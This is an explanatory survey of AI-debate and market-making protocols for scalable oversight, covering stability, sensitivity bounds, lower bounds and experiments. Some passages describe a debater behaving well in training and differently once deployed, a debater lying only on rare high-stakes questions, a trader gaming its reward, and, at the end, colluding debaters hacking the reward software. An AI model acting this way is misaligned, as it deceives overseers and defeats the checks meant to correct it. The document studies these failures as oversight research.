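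Alice says that the main claim is true. Bob gives it a probability of zero, so she gets no opening reward. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 1/q chance, here 1%, of being false. Every random draw from these probabilities contains one false subclaim, so the main claim always comes out false. This matches Bob's probability of zero, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check.

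She now has to pick a subclaim and say whether 99% is too low or too high. If she says too low, she is right 99 times in 100 and gains 0.01 each time. The other time she has picked the false subclaim, and she loses 0.99. Her average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Saying "too high" also earns her nothing on average. If each subclaim splits into another hundred with one hidden flaw, Bob spreads his doubt the same way. Alice could profit only if she knew something about the flaw's location that Bob hadn't included in his odds. For instance, if she knew it wasn't in the first fifty subclaims, she could bet on those. But Bob, as a copy of the same model, should know that too, and would put 2% on each of the other fifty.

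The same odds would work for the 1,024 intervals in the factoring example, so Bob can stop Alice from profiting without finding the factor.

### Stability

An honest argument can also depend on a hundred subclaims all being true. Even if they all are, Bob can say that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 1% chance of being the false one. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only one percentage point on any subclaim, so Alice gains very little by exposing him. The protocol therefore works only for arguments in which small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the main claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability.

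Let z be the list of correct answers to the subclaims and f the rule that combines them. Let z′ be a list of answers drawn at random from Bob's probabilities. An argument has stability ρ if ρ is the smallest number such that, whatever probabilities Bob gives,

P[f(z′) ≠ f(z)] ≤ ρ × max_i P[z′_i ≠ z_i].

The left side is Bob's error about the claim, and the maximum on the right is his largest error about any one subclaim. With a stability of 4, if Bob's error is at most 5% on every subclaim, his error on the claim is at most 20%. Lower numbers are better. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, whose protocol builds on this one, treats stability as equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from query complexity.

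A majority vote in which two thirds of the studies are in favour has a stability of 4. Suppose that 60 out of 90 studies of caffeine are sound and show a benefit. The majority disappears only if at least 15 of those 60 fail together, leaving 45 or fewer. If Bob's probabilities imply that this happens with probability p, the expected number of failures among the 60 is at least 15p. The average chance of failure per study is then at least 15p/60, or p/4, so he must be off by at least p/4 on some study. His error about the majority is therefore at most four times his largest error about a study.

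He can reach this limit, for example, by saying that there is an 80% chance that all 60 studies are fine and a 20% chance that a random 15 of them are not. The chance of failing is then 5% for each study and 20% for the majority.

The next table compares this vote with two less stable arguments. The last column gives the minimum Alice is guaranteed to earn by being honest after three splits of the same kind, if the designers set the weights to suit each argument's stability.

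| Argument | What overturns it | Stability | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies agree | 15 of the 60 fail | 4 | 1/256 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree | Any one of the 50 fails | 50 | 1/6,250,000 |
| All of 100 steps must be right | Any one step fails | 100 | 1/100,000,000 |

### Why honesty earns a minimum reward

Suppose Alice truthfully says that the main claim is true, every split has a stability of 4, and Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero. To stay consistent, he must be off by at least 25% on some subclaim. Alice moves to that subclaim. Bob must then be off by at least 6.25% on a claim below it, and by at least about 1.6% on a claim that a person will judge. His error can shrink by at most a factor of four at each split, but the weights grow by the same factor, so he gains nothing by waiting until a later split to be truthful.

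| If Bob starts telling the truth about | Error he is carrying | Weight | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first set of subclaims | 100% | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| The second set | 25% | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| The third set | 6.25% | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Nothing, until a person judges | 1.5625% | 1 | 1/64 |

Bob does better by agreeing with Alice from the start, since he then loses only the opening reward of 1/256. An honest Alice earns at least that much on average.

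The general calculation is short. Write e_k for Bob's error with k splits still to come, and d for the total number of splits. Alice always moves to the subclaim on which he is most wrong. With k splits to come, her average reward in the round is at least

ρ⁻ᵏ(e_k − ρe_{k−1}) = ρ⁻ᵏe_k − ρ⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾e_{k−1}.

When we add up the rounds, each subtracted term cancels with a term in the next round. The person's judgment earns her e₀, which cancels the last subtracted term and leaves ρ⁻ᵈe_d. The opening reward adds ρ⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾(1 − e_d), so the total is at least ρ⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾, or 1/256 when ρ = 4 and d = 3.

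### The theorem

The main theorem has two parts.

- **Completeness.** If Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim, and every split has a stability of at most ρ, an honest strategy earns her at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however much computing power Bob has.
- **Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to at most C/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where C is the share of questions she answers correctly. The small error η shrinks as Bob does more work.

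Stability appears only in the first part, so Alice can't make a false claim pay by choosing an unstable argument for it.

Developers could also use Alice's average reward to estimate how often she is right. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, suppose she averages 1/300 while Bob plays as well as he can. If η is negligible, she must be answering at least 256/300, or about 85%, of the questions correctly. If Bob has trained badly, developers can infer nothing about her accuracy from the same reward, because she may be earning it from his mistakes.

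A reward of 1/256 is a weak training signal, but a debater who chose branches at random would get a much weaker one. If each claim splits into 90 subclaims, three rounds of splitting produce 729,000 claims at the bottom, so that debater would find a single hidden flaw about once in 729,000 debates.

The bound on Bob's work grows exponentially with q because he has to assign a probability to every combination of answers. There are 1,024 combinations for ten subclaims and about 10²⁷ for 90 studies, so the proof gives no practical strategy if Alice splits the caffeine vote into all 90 studies at once. She could group the studies into small batches, but this adds a level to the debate, and each additional level with a stability of 4 divides the guaranteed reward by four.

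### How Bob can find the right odds

Bob may not be able to give good odds on subclaims he can't solve, but the proof only needs him to give probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth.

Bob's odds need to hold up only against bets that Alice can think of. He is roughly like a weather forecaster who doesn't know whether it will rain tomorrow. If she says 30% and it rains on 30% of such days, nobody who knows only what she knows can make money betting against her, though someone with a better satellite could.

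The proof builds these odds step by step:

1. Give equal probability to every combination of answers.
2. Look for a way of betting, based on Alice's own strategy, that would make a profit on average against the current odds.
3. If there is one, adjust the odds slightly in the direction that removes the profit.
4. Stop when no such bet makes more than a tiny profit.

This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a guess through repeated small corrections. A bound on its total error shows that the process must stop after a limited number of corrections. That number depends on q and on the profit Bob will tolerate, but not on how hard the subclaims are. Bob can then reproduce the final odds by consulting copies of Alice's strategy and combining the results, so his work exceeds hers by a limited factor.

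But nobody could carry out this construction, because checking whether a bet makes a profit requires the right answers to the subclaims, which may take exponential time to find. The proof shows that a low-compute strategy for Bob exists, but training has to find it.

Bob also has to know what Alice knows. A reader of the 2025 post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or the material she is working from. Otherwise, he expects Alice to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

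### What the correction changed

The main theorem in the 2025 preprint had an error. That version defined stability with conditional probabilities (the probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones). The corrected version uses marginal probabilities (the overall probability that each subclaim is true).

Suppose Bob may be off by at most 5% on each caffeine study, whatever he has said about the earlier ones. The 60 favourable studies then can't all depend on one unlucky event. About three will fail in a typical draw, and the chance that 15 or more fail is less than one in a million, so the vote is almost perfectly stable by the old definition. If the 5% limit applies only to marginal probabilities, Bob can concentrate the failures in one draw out of five, and the majority fails 20% of the time.

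The old definition was also stricter in requiring the error about a claim to be smaller than the largest error allowed on its subclaims. Barnes pointed out in a comment on the 2025 post that this ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof whose every step must be right. The corrected version lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each split and shrinks the guaranteed reward to match. If Alice repeatedly halves a proof of about a million steps, each split has a stability of 2, because both halves must be right. After 20 splits, her guaranteed reward is about one in two million. Distinguishing honesty from lying requires Bob's error η to be smaller still, and his work grows roughly with 1/η². So the protocol no longer excludes such proofs, but they require a very large amount of work from Bob.

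The correction also weakens an earlier reason for optimism. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025 that a stable version of an argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each claim that people judge. Their method replaces each judgment with a majority vote, an idea from John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. This doesn't help under the new definition, which allows for errors that all occur together. If nine pieces of evidence agree on a step, five have to fail before the vote changes, so the vote has a stability of 9/5. An argument that needs 100 such steps has a stability of 180, compared with 100 without the votes. Even under the old definition, somebody had to establish that the evidence was independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving asked in their post whether a human judge could do that.

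### True arguments that the protocol rejects

Suppose the designers set the weights for a stability of 4, but Alice makes an honest argument with a stability of 100. Bob can deny her claim and spread his error across the subclaims. After three splits, he is off by one part in a million on the claim that a person judges, and Alice's reward is only as large as that error. She would get about the same reward for a lie with a flaw that nobody can find, so her answers to such questions carry little information.

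For this reason, Barnes doesn't think the protocol solves the examples in her original post on obfuscated arguments. The difficulty there was telling long honest arguments from dishonest ones, and she notes that a judge could always stay safe by ignoring anything that might be obfuscated. Prover-estimator debate does better than that because it rewards stable arguments, while Alice gains nothing from the rest. How much this helps depends on how many true claims have stable arguments.

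Barnes gives some reasons for hope. It may be hard to build obfuscated arguments for whatever claim a debater chooses, and the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have won more often if they had relied on several separate lines of evidence. But she cites Christiano's counterexample of a model that has learned to translate a language without being taught by example. The model may translate a sentence correctly without having any compact argument that would convince a person the translation is right.

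Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. Debaters argue about whether a textbook proof, which they can see but the judge can't, uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater can offer another correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer. Pfau chose this task because it resembles giving research advice, and he wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in this task.

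Unstable questions also make the average reward harder to interpret. If a tenth of the questions have no stable argument, an honest Alice may earn only nine tenths of 1/256. A dishonest Alice could earn the same by lying on a tenth of the questions when all of them have stable arguments.

The human judge can add instability too. Charlie Steiner imagined people who rate cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. Alice could take a claim that a treatment usually works and split it into subclaims about how often it fails. If Bob predicts what people would say about each, his estimates contradict each other and he loses the consistency check. He could keep his estimates consistent, but then he would disagree with the human judge in the last round.

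### Honest on average, against an opponent who has caught up

The soundness guarantee covers the average over a set of questions. If Alice lies on one question in 10,000, her guaranteed loss is one ten-thousandth of an already small reward, which Bob's error η could easily hide. That may be acceptable if her mistakes are scattered at random, but it is much less reassuring if she lies only on the few questions where a lie would do the most damage.

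The guarantee also depends on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy knowing that the other will see it and make the best reply. Economists use the idea for a large firm that announces how much it will produce before a smaller rival decides. Here Alice leads and Bob follows. If almost all questions have stable arguments that Alice can make, she answers almost all of them correctly in every such equilibrium.

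This is weaker than making honesty a dominant strategy. No single set of odds works for Bob against every Alice, because the odds have to fit the way she currently hides her mistakes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that his winning strategy may depend on hers in complicated ways. Whenever Alice finds a new way to hide a flaw during training, she earns rewards for lying until Bob learns to correct his odds. Developers would have to train Bob enough after each change in her strategy for him to catch up. An early attempt with a small language model, reported in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), did not produce truthful reasoning.

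### Handing proofs to a machine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest avoiding the worst cases of instability by sending precise mathematical subclaims to a proof checker, a program such as Lean that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. A million-step proof is poorly suited to debate, because one bad step ruins it and Bob can spread a lie thinly across all the steps. A proof checker checks every step, so the whole proof becomes a single subclaim with a known answer. The debaters are left with claims that depend on human judgment. For these claims, it is more natural to rely on several pieces of evidence, and people are right to distrust an argument that fails if one piece does.

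In the factoring example, a checker could verify both the primality test and the number's failure of it, which would settle the question.

The checker confirms only the formal statement it receives. Somebody still has to decide whether that statement means the same as the original claim, and the debaters may have to argue about this in ordinary language. Many fragile arguments can't go to a checker at all. A program can't check whether each clause of the thousand-clause contract is sound, because soundness has no formal definition there, so Alice's honest argument still has a stability of 1,000.

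## How far can debate reach when human judgment is a black box?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen, October 2026) presents a protocol that handles the same arguments as prover-estimator debate without asking Bob for odds. It also proves that no protocol can do much better on these arguments while human judgment remains a black box.

The debate runs as follows:

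1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits it into parts and states her answer to every part. A rule that everyone knows in advance, such as "true if most of the parts are true", must turn those answers into the answer she has already given.
3. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to errors about the parts. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses at once.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one part at random, using weights that depend on the rule and on Alice's answers. Alice then has to defend her answer to that part in the same way.
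5. After d splits, a person judges the part that is left. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

Bob only has to understand how the parts of Alice's argument support her conclusion, whereas in the prime-counting game he had to know where the error was. If Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime because none of 1,024 intervals contains a factor, a factor in any one of them would disprove her claim. Bob wins by pointing this out, without looking for the factor.

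### Fractional block sensitivity

The measure of sensitivity comes from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. A set of parts is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those parts changes the conclusion. We give each sensitive block B a weight w_B, and the fractional block sensitivity is the answer to this linear program:

maximise Σ w_B, where no weight is negative and, for each part, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

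Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies show that caffeine helps learning. She loses her majority only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, which leaves 49. We can spread weight equally over all possible groups of 17. Each study belongs to 17/66 of the groups, so the total weight can reach 66/17, or about 3.9, before any study carries more than 1. This total is the fractional block sensitivity, which is the same quantity as stability, so it is close to the 4 for 60 studies out of 90. As *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) explains, requiring every weight to be 0 or 1 would give ordinary block sensitivity instead. The best choice would then be three non-overlapping groups of 17, for a total of 3.

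Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual gives a weight t_i to each part i:

minimise Σ t_i, where no weight is negative and, for each sensitive block, the weights of its parts add up to at least 1.

For the caffeine studies, Bob gives a weight of 1/17 to each of the 66 favourable studies and 0 to the other 33. Every group of 17 then has a weight of 1, and the total is again 66/17. The two programs always have the same answer. Bob picks each part with a probability proportional to its weight, so here he picks one of the 66 with equal probability.

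The two programs describe a game in which Alice hides a lie in a sensitive block and Bob looks at one part. The first program gives Alice's best way to hide the lie, and the second gives Bob's best way to search. If both play this way, Bob finds a false part with probability 1 over the sensitivity, about 26% here. To be certain of the majority, he would have to confirm 50 studies. That number is the certificate complexity, which *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) defines as the size of the smallest set that overlaps every sensitive block.

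| What Alice says | What overturns it | Sensitivity | What Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies agree | Any 17 of the 66 | 3.9 | One of the 66 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree | Any one of the 50 | 50 | One of the 50 |
| All 99 steps are right | Any one step | 99 | One of the 99 |
| Step 12 is wrong, so the proof fails | Step 12 being right | 1 | Step 12 |
| The data are genuine and 66 of 99 analyses agree | The data, or any 17 of the 66 | 4.9 | The data 20% of the time, otherwise one of the 66 |

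The third and fourth rows use the same rule, that every step must be right. Sensitivity depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule, so it is much easier to argue that a chain of reasoning is broken than to argue that it holds.

The last row shows why Bob needs unequal weights. If he picked from all 100 parts with equal probability, he would check the data in only one debate out of 100. The single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues, however, rely on equal weights. Their robustness condition is a special case of low sensitivity, because if errors in up to 1% of the answers can't change the result, the sensitivity is at most 100.

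### Why Bob catches a lie

If Alice's main answer is false, she loses with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever she does. The proof follows the debate down one split at a time:

1. Alice is defending a false answer. Her answers to the parts must lead to it, or she loses at once.
2. The correct answers to the parts would lead to the opposite conclusion. The parts she has answered falsely therefore form a sensitive block.
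3. Bob's weights on that block add up to at least 1, and all his weights together add up to at most ρ. He therefore picks a part from the block with a probability of at least 1/ρ, although he doesn't know which parts are in it.
4. If he does, Alice is again defending a false answer, and the same reasoning applies to the next split.

After d splits, there is at least a 1/ρᵈ chance that she has already lost or is defending a false answer to a person, who rejects it.

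With 99 parts in each split, three splits and a limit of 4, Bob wins at least one debate in 64. Catching a lie therefore takes at most about 64 debates on average, and the probability of catching it within 293 debates is 99%. Each debate needs one human judgment, whereas the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves, or bottom-level questions that a person can judge.

An honest Alice never loses if all her splits stay within the limit and she knows the right answer to every part, so developers could reject an answer after a single loss. But this leaves little room for mistakes. Suppose Alice is honest but mispredicts what people would say on 1% of the questions that reach them. She then loses 1% of her debates, while the theorem guarantees only that a liar loses at least 1.6%. Over 293 debates, she would have about a 95% chance of losing at least once. Developers would have to compare loss rates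 instead, and telling 1% from 1.6% would take thousands of debates.

### Honesty on each question

Bob's instructions in the new protocol are the same against every Alice, unlike the estimator's odds, so Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. For Bob this is true only over many debates. In a single debate he would do better to go straight to the flaw if he knew where it was, but over enough repetitions picking at random wins almost every time.

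The guarantee also holds for each question separately, not only on average. The new protocol doesn't need the average-case analysis that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had believed necessary three months earlier for the same class of problems. If Alice lies on only one question in 10,000, a few hundred debates on that question will probably expose her, but someone has to run them.

Honesty is dominant only where Alice has an honest argument within the sensitivity limit. Suppose every clause of the thousand-clause contract is sound. If Alice says so, her argument has a sensitivity of 1,000 and she loses at once. If she lies and says that clause 7 is unsound, the sensitivity is 1, and she can hide the lie in the two remaining splits. Bob is then guaranteed to catch her in only one debate out of 16. An Alice trained on single debates could therefore learn to call sound contracts unsound. Developers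 could remove the advantage of lying by running a hundred debates on each question and counting one loss as defeat. But Alice would then almost always lose whether she lied or not, so the results would not show whether the contract was sound.

A good strategy can also exist without training ever finding it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from verdicts. The paper constructs problems on which a learner makes at most, say, ten mistakes if every verdict is right, but wrong verdicts force on the order of ten mistakes each. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, each wrong label adds roughly one mistake in the long run.

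### Why no black-box protocol does much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of queries, and they make the checker's task as easy as they can. Bob and the judge work together, both honest, and see the whole tree from the start. They can exchange any messages they like with Alice. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, they still need at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

queries to human judgment to reach the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false.

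The proof also works by hiding errors. Suppose the claim about caffeine is true and each of three splits has 66 favourable parts out of 99. The conclusion then rests on 66³ = 287,496 favourable judgments at the bottom of the tree. Reversing 17³ = 4,913 of them, in the right pattern, makes the claim false. However the checkers choose their queries, there is some such set of 4,913 for which each query has, on average, at most a 1.7% chance of hitting a reversed judgment. If every query misses, the checkers see exactly what they would have seen if the claim were true, so they need at least 47 queries to be right 90% of the time. The new protocol catches 90% of lies within 134 debates, which is less than three times the minimum.

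When every part of an argument must be right, the bound allows no saving over checking every leaf of the tree. With three splits into 99 parts each, ρᵈ is 970,299, which is the number of leaves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether a protocol of this kind needs stability. The bound largely answers that question, because it shows that a protocol that can only query human judgment does need it.

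The bound counts Bob's predictions of human judgment as well as the judge's queries, so it doesn't conflict with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' finding that a judge has to read very little of a debate between all-powerful debaters. Doubly efficient debate could settle the same tree with one human judgment, but the debaters would first have to work through every leaf. A current model could probably make the 970,299 predictions this requires, but a tree with ten splits instead of three would have about 9 × 10¹⁹ leaves. At a sensitivity of 4, catching a lie in that larger tree would still take only about a million debates.

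Two assumptions limit what the bound rules out. The first is that the questions at the leaves of the tree are all different, since one query would answer them all if they were the same. The second is that the checkers can't infer one answer from another. Real judgments have patterns, and somebody who rejects one study for having no control group will probably reject another that lacks one. The proof allows any set of judgments to be reversed, including sets that no actual person would produce, so human judgment may be easier to check than the bound suggests. The bound also applies to one given tree, and Alice may be able to find a less sensitive argument for the same claim.

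### Possible ways past the barrier

Li and colleagues discuss two directions but give no protocol for either. First, Bob could use his own knowledge. At present he picks studies by their place in the argument and ignores anything he may know about caffeine, although he can solve the same problems as Alice. Second, the lower bound allows Alice unlimited computing power, so a protocol might gain something from the limits on a real Alice.

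The other direction is to give up the black box, as single-prover proofs for PSPACE do. This would require reading the code behind human judgment, and the researchers find it implausible that anyone could. They leave open whether a smaller departure from the black box would help. One example would be to assume that human judgment has extra structure, like the low-degree oracles of Chen and colleagues, though nobody has shown that it does.

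Another option is for whoever answers a query to sign the answer digitally. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that with such signatures a single AI can show that it carried out a computation correctly using genuine answers, while the verifier does little work. This requires neither an honest opponent nor low sensitivity, so it would work even for an argument with a million indispensable steps. It also keeps the underlying data secret, which is useful when, for example, an employer wants to know whether a worker is medically fit but has no right to see the medical records. The paper also shows that without signatures, no protocol can do this for some computations. This limit applies to debate too, since if both debaters have the records, the dishonest one can reveal them.

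But nobody can forge a signature, so the signer must have given every answer the computation uses. If the signer is a person, that person has to make all 970,299 judgments, and the method saves only the verifier's time. Signing is easy for a database, or for a model running on trusted hardware. Developers could have a model of human judgment sign its predictions, but the signatures would prove only that the predictions came from that model. People would still have to check whether they agreed with the predictions.

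## What changes with one arguer, many arguers, or a game that is not zero-sum?

A developer can drop the opponent, as single-prover protocols do. Self-proving models, which Guan and colleagues describe as related work, learn to give an interactive proof with each answer, but only for computations that already have such proofs. In market making, which Hubinger proposed in *AI safety via market making* (2020), the arguments are still open-ended, but one model makes all of them. A separate model forecasts what a person will believe after hearing them.

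### Forecasting what a person will believe

Call the two models the predictor and the trader. For a yes-or-no question, a training run goes like this:

1. The predictor states the probability that a person will say yes at the end.
2. The trader, which can also put questions to the predictor, offers the argument that will move this forecast furthest in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new forecast.
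4. They repeat this until the forecast stops changing or they reach a fixed number of rounds.
5. A person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*.

The trader's reward in each round is the distance the forecast moves, |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|. The predictor's penalty for a forecast pₜ is

−p* ln pₜ − (1 − p*) ln(1 − pₜ),

which is smallest when pₜ equals p*. After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the trader.

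Suppose the question is whether Bali would make a better holiday than Alaska, and the person ends up at 65%. With made-up forecasts, a run might look like this:

| Forecast | Predictor's penalty | Trader's next argument | Trader's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.65 | The passport won't arrive in time for Bali | 0.45 |
| 15% | 1.29 | An expedited passport takes two weeks | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.65 | The expedited service costs extra | 0.05 |
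| 65% | 0.65 | None that moves the forecast | 0 |

The predictor's worst mistake was overreacting to the passport problem. With more training, it should learn that this problem has an answer, and eventually it should predict 65% before the trader argues.

Hubinger compares this to a prediction market in which traders can influence the event they bet on. Suppose a share costs 60p and pays £1 if the answer is yes. A trader who can raise the chance of a yes to 90% can buy 100 shares for £60 and make them worth £90 on average. If the price is stable, no profitable manipulation is left. In market making, the manipulations are arguments, so a stable forecast should match what the person would believe after hearing every argument that could change their mind.

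### The case for a forecaster

The predictor's penalty depends only on how well it forecasts the person's final view, so it has no incentive to favor a side. On open-ended questions, it assigns probabilities to whole written answers. Hubinger expects these probabilities to reflect every position that might convince the person, whereas a debate covers only the two that the debaters choose.

The trader has a motive to mislead, and Hubinger borrows cross-examination to counter it. In each round the trader can question the copy of itself that made the previous argument. Exposing a lie moves the forecast and earns the trader a reward.

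Hubinger's main argument concerns how far ahead the models plan. A debater has to plan over a whole debate but must not pursue goals beyond it. Otherwise it might behave well in training to get deployed, and then behave differently. The predictor and the trader need to consider only the current round. Hubinger thinks it would be easier to detect whether a model plans ahead at all than whether its plans stop at the end of a debate. He suggests using transparency tools and the predictor itself to check for planning, but says it is unknown whether this would work.

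Market making also depends on that check. A trader that planned ahead could release information in small pieces, ordered to swing the forecast back and forth, and collect a reward for each swing. Christiano had rejected Katja Grace's older scheme, which rewards a liar for each change of mind it causes, because the liar would split up its information in the same way.

### How far market making could reach

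In Hubinger's first version of market making, the person must work out the answer from the arguments alone. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this limits the method to something like NP, where a person can check the whole proof. If a person can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of 1,024 numbers, a debate needs about ten rounds, each halving the list, while market making needs about a thousand additions.

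Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the predictor's own forecasts as evidence. The person then listens to only two kinds of argument:

- The list has one number, so that number is the sum.
- The predictor forecasts x for the first half of the list and y for the second half, and x + y = z, so the sum is z.

For the list 3, 8, 2, 5, the trader cites forecasts of 11 and 7, and the person checks that they add up to 18.

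The proof is by induction on the length of the list. If the predictor is wrong about a list of one number, the trader can profit by pointing to that number, so a predictor that leaves the trader no profit must be right about lists of one. For a longer list, suppose the predictor is right about all shorter ones. Its forecasts for the two halves are then correct, and the only argument the person will accept leads to the correct total. Any other forecast for the whole list would let the trader profit. So the predictor must be right about lists of every length, even though the person never does more than one addition.

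Hubinger extended this argument to R, the class of yes-or-no questions that some computer program can always answer given enough time and memory. The person checks one step of the program, and the trader cites the predictor's forecast for the rest. The program's memory may be too large to read, so the proof also needs pointers, tamper-proof references that let the person look up only the relevant part. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* places market making without pointers at EXP, above plain debate at PSPACE but below debate with cross-examination at NEXP.

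Irving gives a similar ranking in an online comment, placing market making at R if it can use pointers. He thinks such rankings are useful because, other things being equal, a method in a higher class should give unreliable humans more help in noticing problems. But he suspects, without a formal argument, that R is not the right result for market making once the theory accounts for practical obstacles, such as how little data people can provide.

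The proof assumes a perfect predictor, and the person relies on that assumption but can't check it. Early in training, the predictor might output 12 as the sum of 3 and 8. The trader could then cite this to show that the whole list adds up to 19, and the person would reward the wrong answer. One reader suggested that correct answers would spread from the shortest lists to longer ones. Shah doubted that most real questions have an obvious simpler case to start from. Without one, false forecasts can support each other. For example, the forecast that 8 − 5 = 2 can rest on the forecast that 2 + 5 = 8, and vice versa. A debater can expose this kind of circular support if the circle is short enough to appear in the transcript.

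### Will the forecast settle on the truth?

Once the predictor is always right, the trader earns nothing, so it has an incentive to become unpredictable. Shah gives an example in which 1,000 coins have been tossed and the person can look at one per round for ten rounds. The person estimates the number of heads by counting each unseen coin as half a head. If the trader always reveals the same ten coins, the predictor can forecast the final estimate and the trader earns nothing. If it picks coins at random, each one typically moves the estimate by about half a head, and the trader earns a reward every round. The predictor then learns to forecast something close to 500. Even if 700 coins came up heads, the person's estimate can't rise above 505, because the person sees only ten coins.

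Hubinger answered that a trader doesn't meet his requirement of looking only at the current step if it considers how its own habits shape the predictor's forecasts. Shah doubted that training would produce a trader that ignores this effect.

Other readers pointed out that a stable opinion may be wrong. An argument that persuades the person to stop reading also stops the forecast from changing. Some questions may also take far longer to settle than any question in training. One reader imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, which people still argue about. Hubinger said that a predictor's behaviour on such questions would depend on facts about neural networks that nobody really knows.

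### What researchers have built

Neither of two published attempts at market making trained the models. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), Holmes built a toy version showing that openly available language models can play both trader and predictor. It left out the reinforcement learning that would train the models to play better based on their results.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on five sets of factual, commonsense and ethical questions. In each run, one model acted as both predictor and trader. As predictor, it gave a judgment, its reasons and a probability, and as trader, it argued for whatever would shift that probability most. The run ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of one another. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the first and last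 judgments.

Accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen models, depending on the question set. Average changes for the GPT and Llama models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. The paper also reports accuracy up to 8% higher than debate's.

This is weak evidence about Hubinger's proposal. No person took part, so the predictor gave its own opinion instead of forecasting a person's. The models also had up to ten attempts, and the extra thinking may explain part of the gain. The stopping rule was loose too, since probabilities of 45%, 50% and 55% would count as settled. Gho and colleagues assumed that both sides acted in good faith, so the experiment doesn't show what a deceptive trader could do.

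### Who speaks first

In an ordinary debate, speaking order can give one side an advantage. In the 2018 digit experiment, with four pixels and no requirement that the liar commit to a digit, the honest debater's win rate was 17.4 percentage points higher when the liar moved first. Moving second helps in this game because the second player can ignore the previous move and follow whatever plan would have won for the first player. When the liar had to commit, the gap shrank to 2.9 points.

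Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous moves, paired debates or a points bonus. Kovařík and Carey choose the order at random, which makes the choice of opening answers a symmetric game.

| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Both debaters speak at once | Play may be noisier and harder to learn, because the best strategy may involve randomising |
| Hold two debates with the order reversed | The judge has twice as much to read and assess |
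| Give the disadvantaged side a bonus, as Go gives the second player 6.5 points | The judge has to give graded scores, or verdicts noisy enough to act like them |
| Choose the order at random | The order can still decide a single debate |

### Changing the scores and the players

Graded scores could also discourage desperate lies. Suppose Alice expects to lose narrowly, with a score of −0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. A risky lie would give her a 30% chance of scoring 0.1 and a 70% chance of scoring −0.8. If only winning matters, the lie raises her chance of winning from zero to 30%. If the score matters, it lowers her expected score from −0.2 to −0.53. But Irving and colleagues don't know how to ask people for such scores. A losing debater's gambles can also be useful, since they may turn up a subtle but important argument.

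Another variant lets each debater see its opponent's activations (the network's internal signals) from earlier turns. Bob could then easily tell when Alice was lying on purpose, but he would still have to convince a judge who may not be able to interpret those signals. Training must treat the shared activations as fixed, or Alice could learn to shape hers to manipulate Bob. Prover-estimator debate needs a similar mechanism, because Bob has to know what Alice knows.

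Developers could also use a new pair of debaters for every turn. The judge decides which member of each pair made the better statement, so each pair plays its own zero-sum game. A debater then has no reason to defend a lie told by an earlier debater on the same side. But the judge has to assess statements from the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than picking an overall winner. An amateur can count the score at the end of a Go game without knowing which moves were mistakes. Games with many players are also harder to solve, and the most impressive training results in 2018 came from two-player zero-sum games. Market making avoids the judging problem by rewarding each argument for how far it moves a forecast, although that measures persuasion rather than truth.

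### Rewarding both sides

Rewarding both debaters for honesty can lead them to agree on a lie. If each debater earns a point whenever the judge thinks it was honest, Bob gets the same point whether he exposes Alice's lie or says nothing.

In a game that is not zero-sum, memory of earlier debates makes collusion easier, because debaters could keep a truce going by threatening to retaliate against whoever breaks it. In a zero-sum game, according to Irving and colleagues, remembering earlier debates doesn't change optimal play. But a very capable debater might hack the reward software so that both sides win forever, which would make the game no longer zero-sum. Its opponent could win the debate by reporting the attempt, but might gain more by going along with it.

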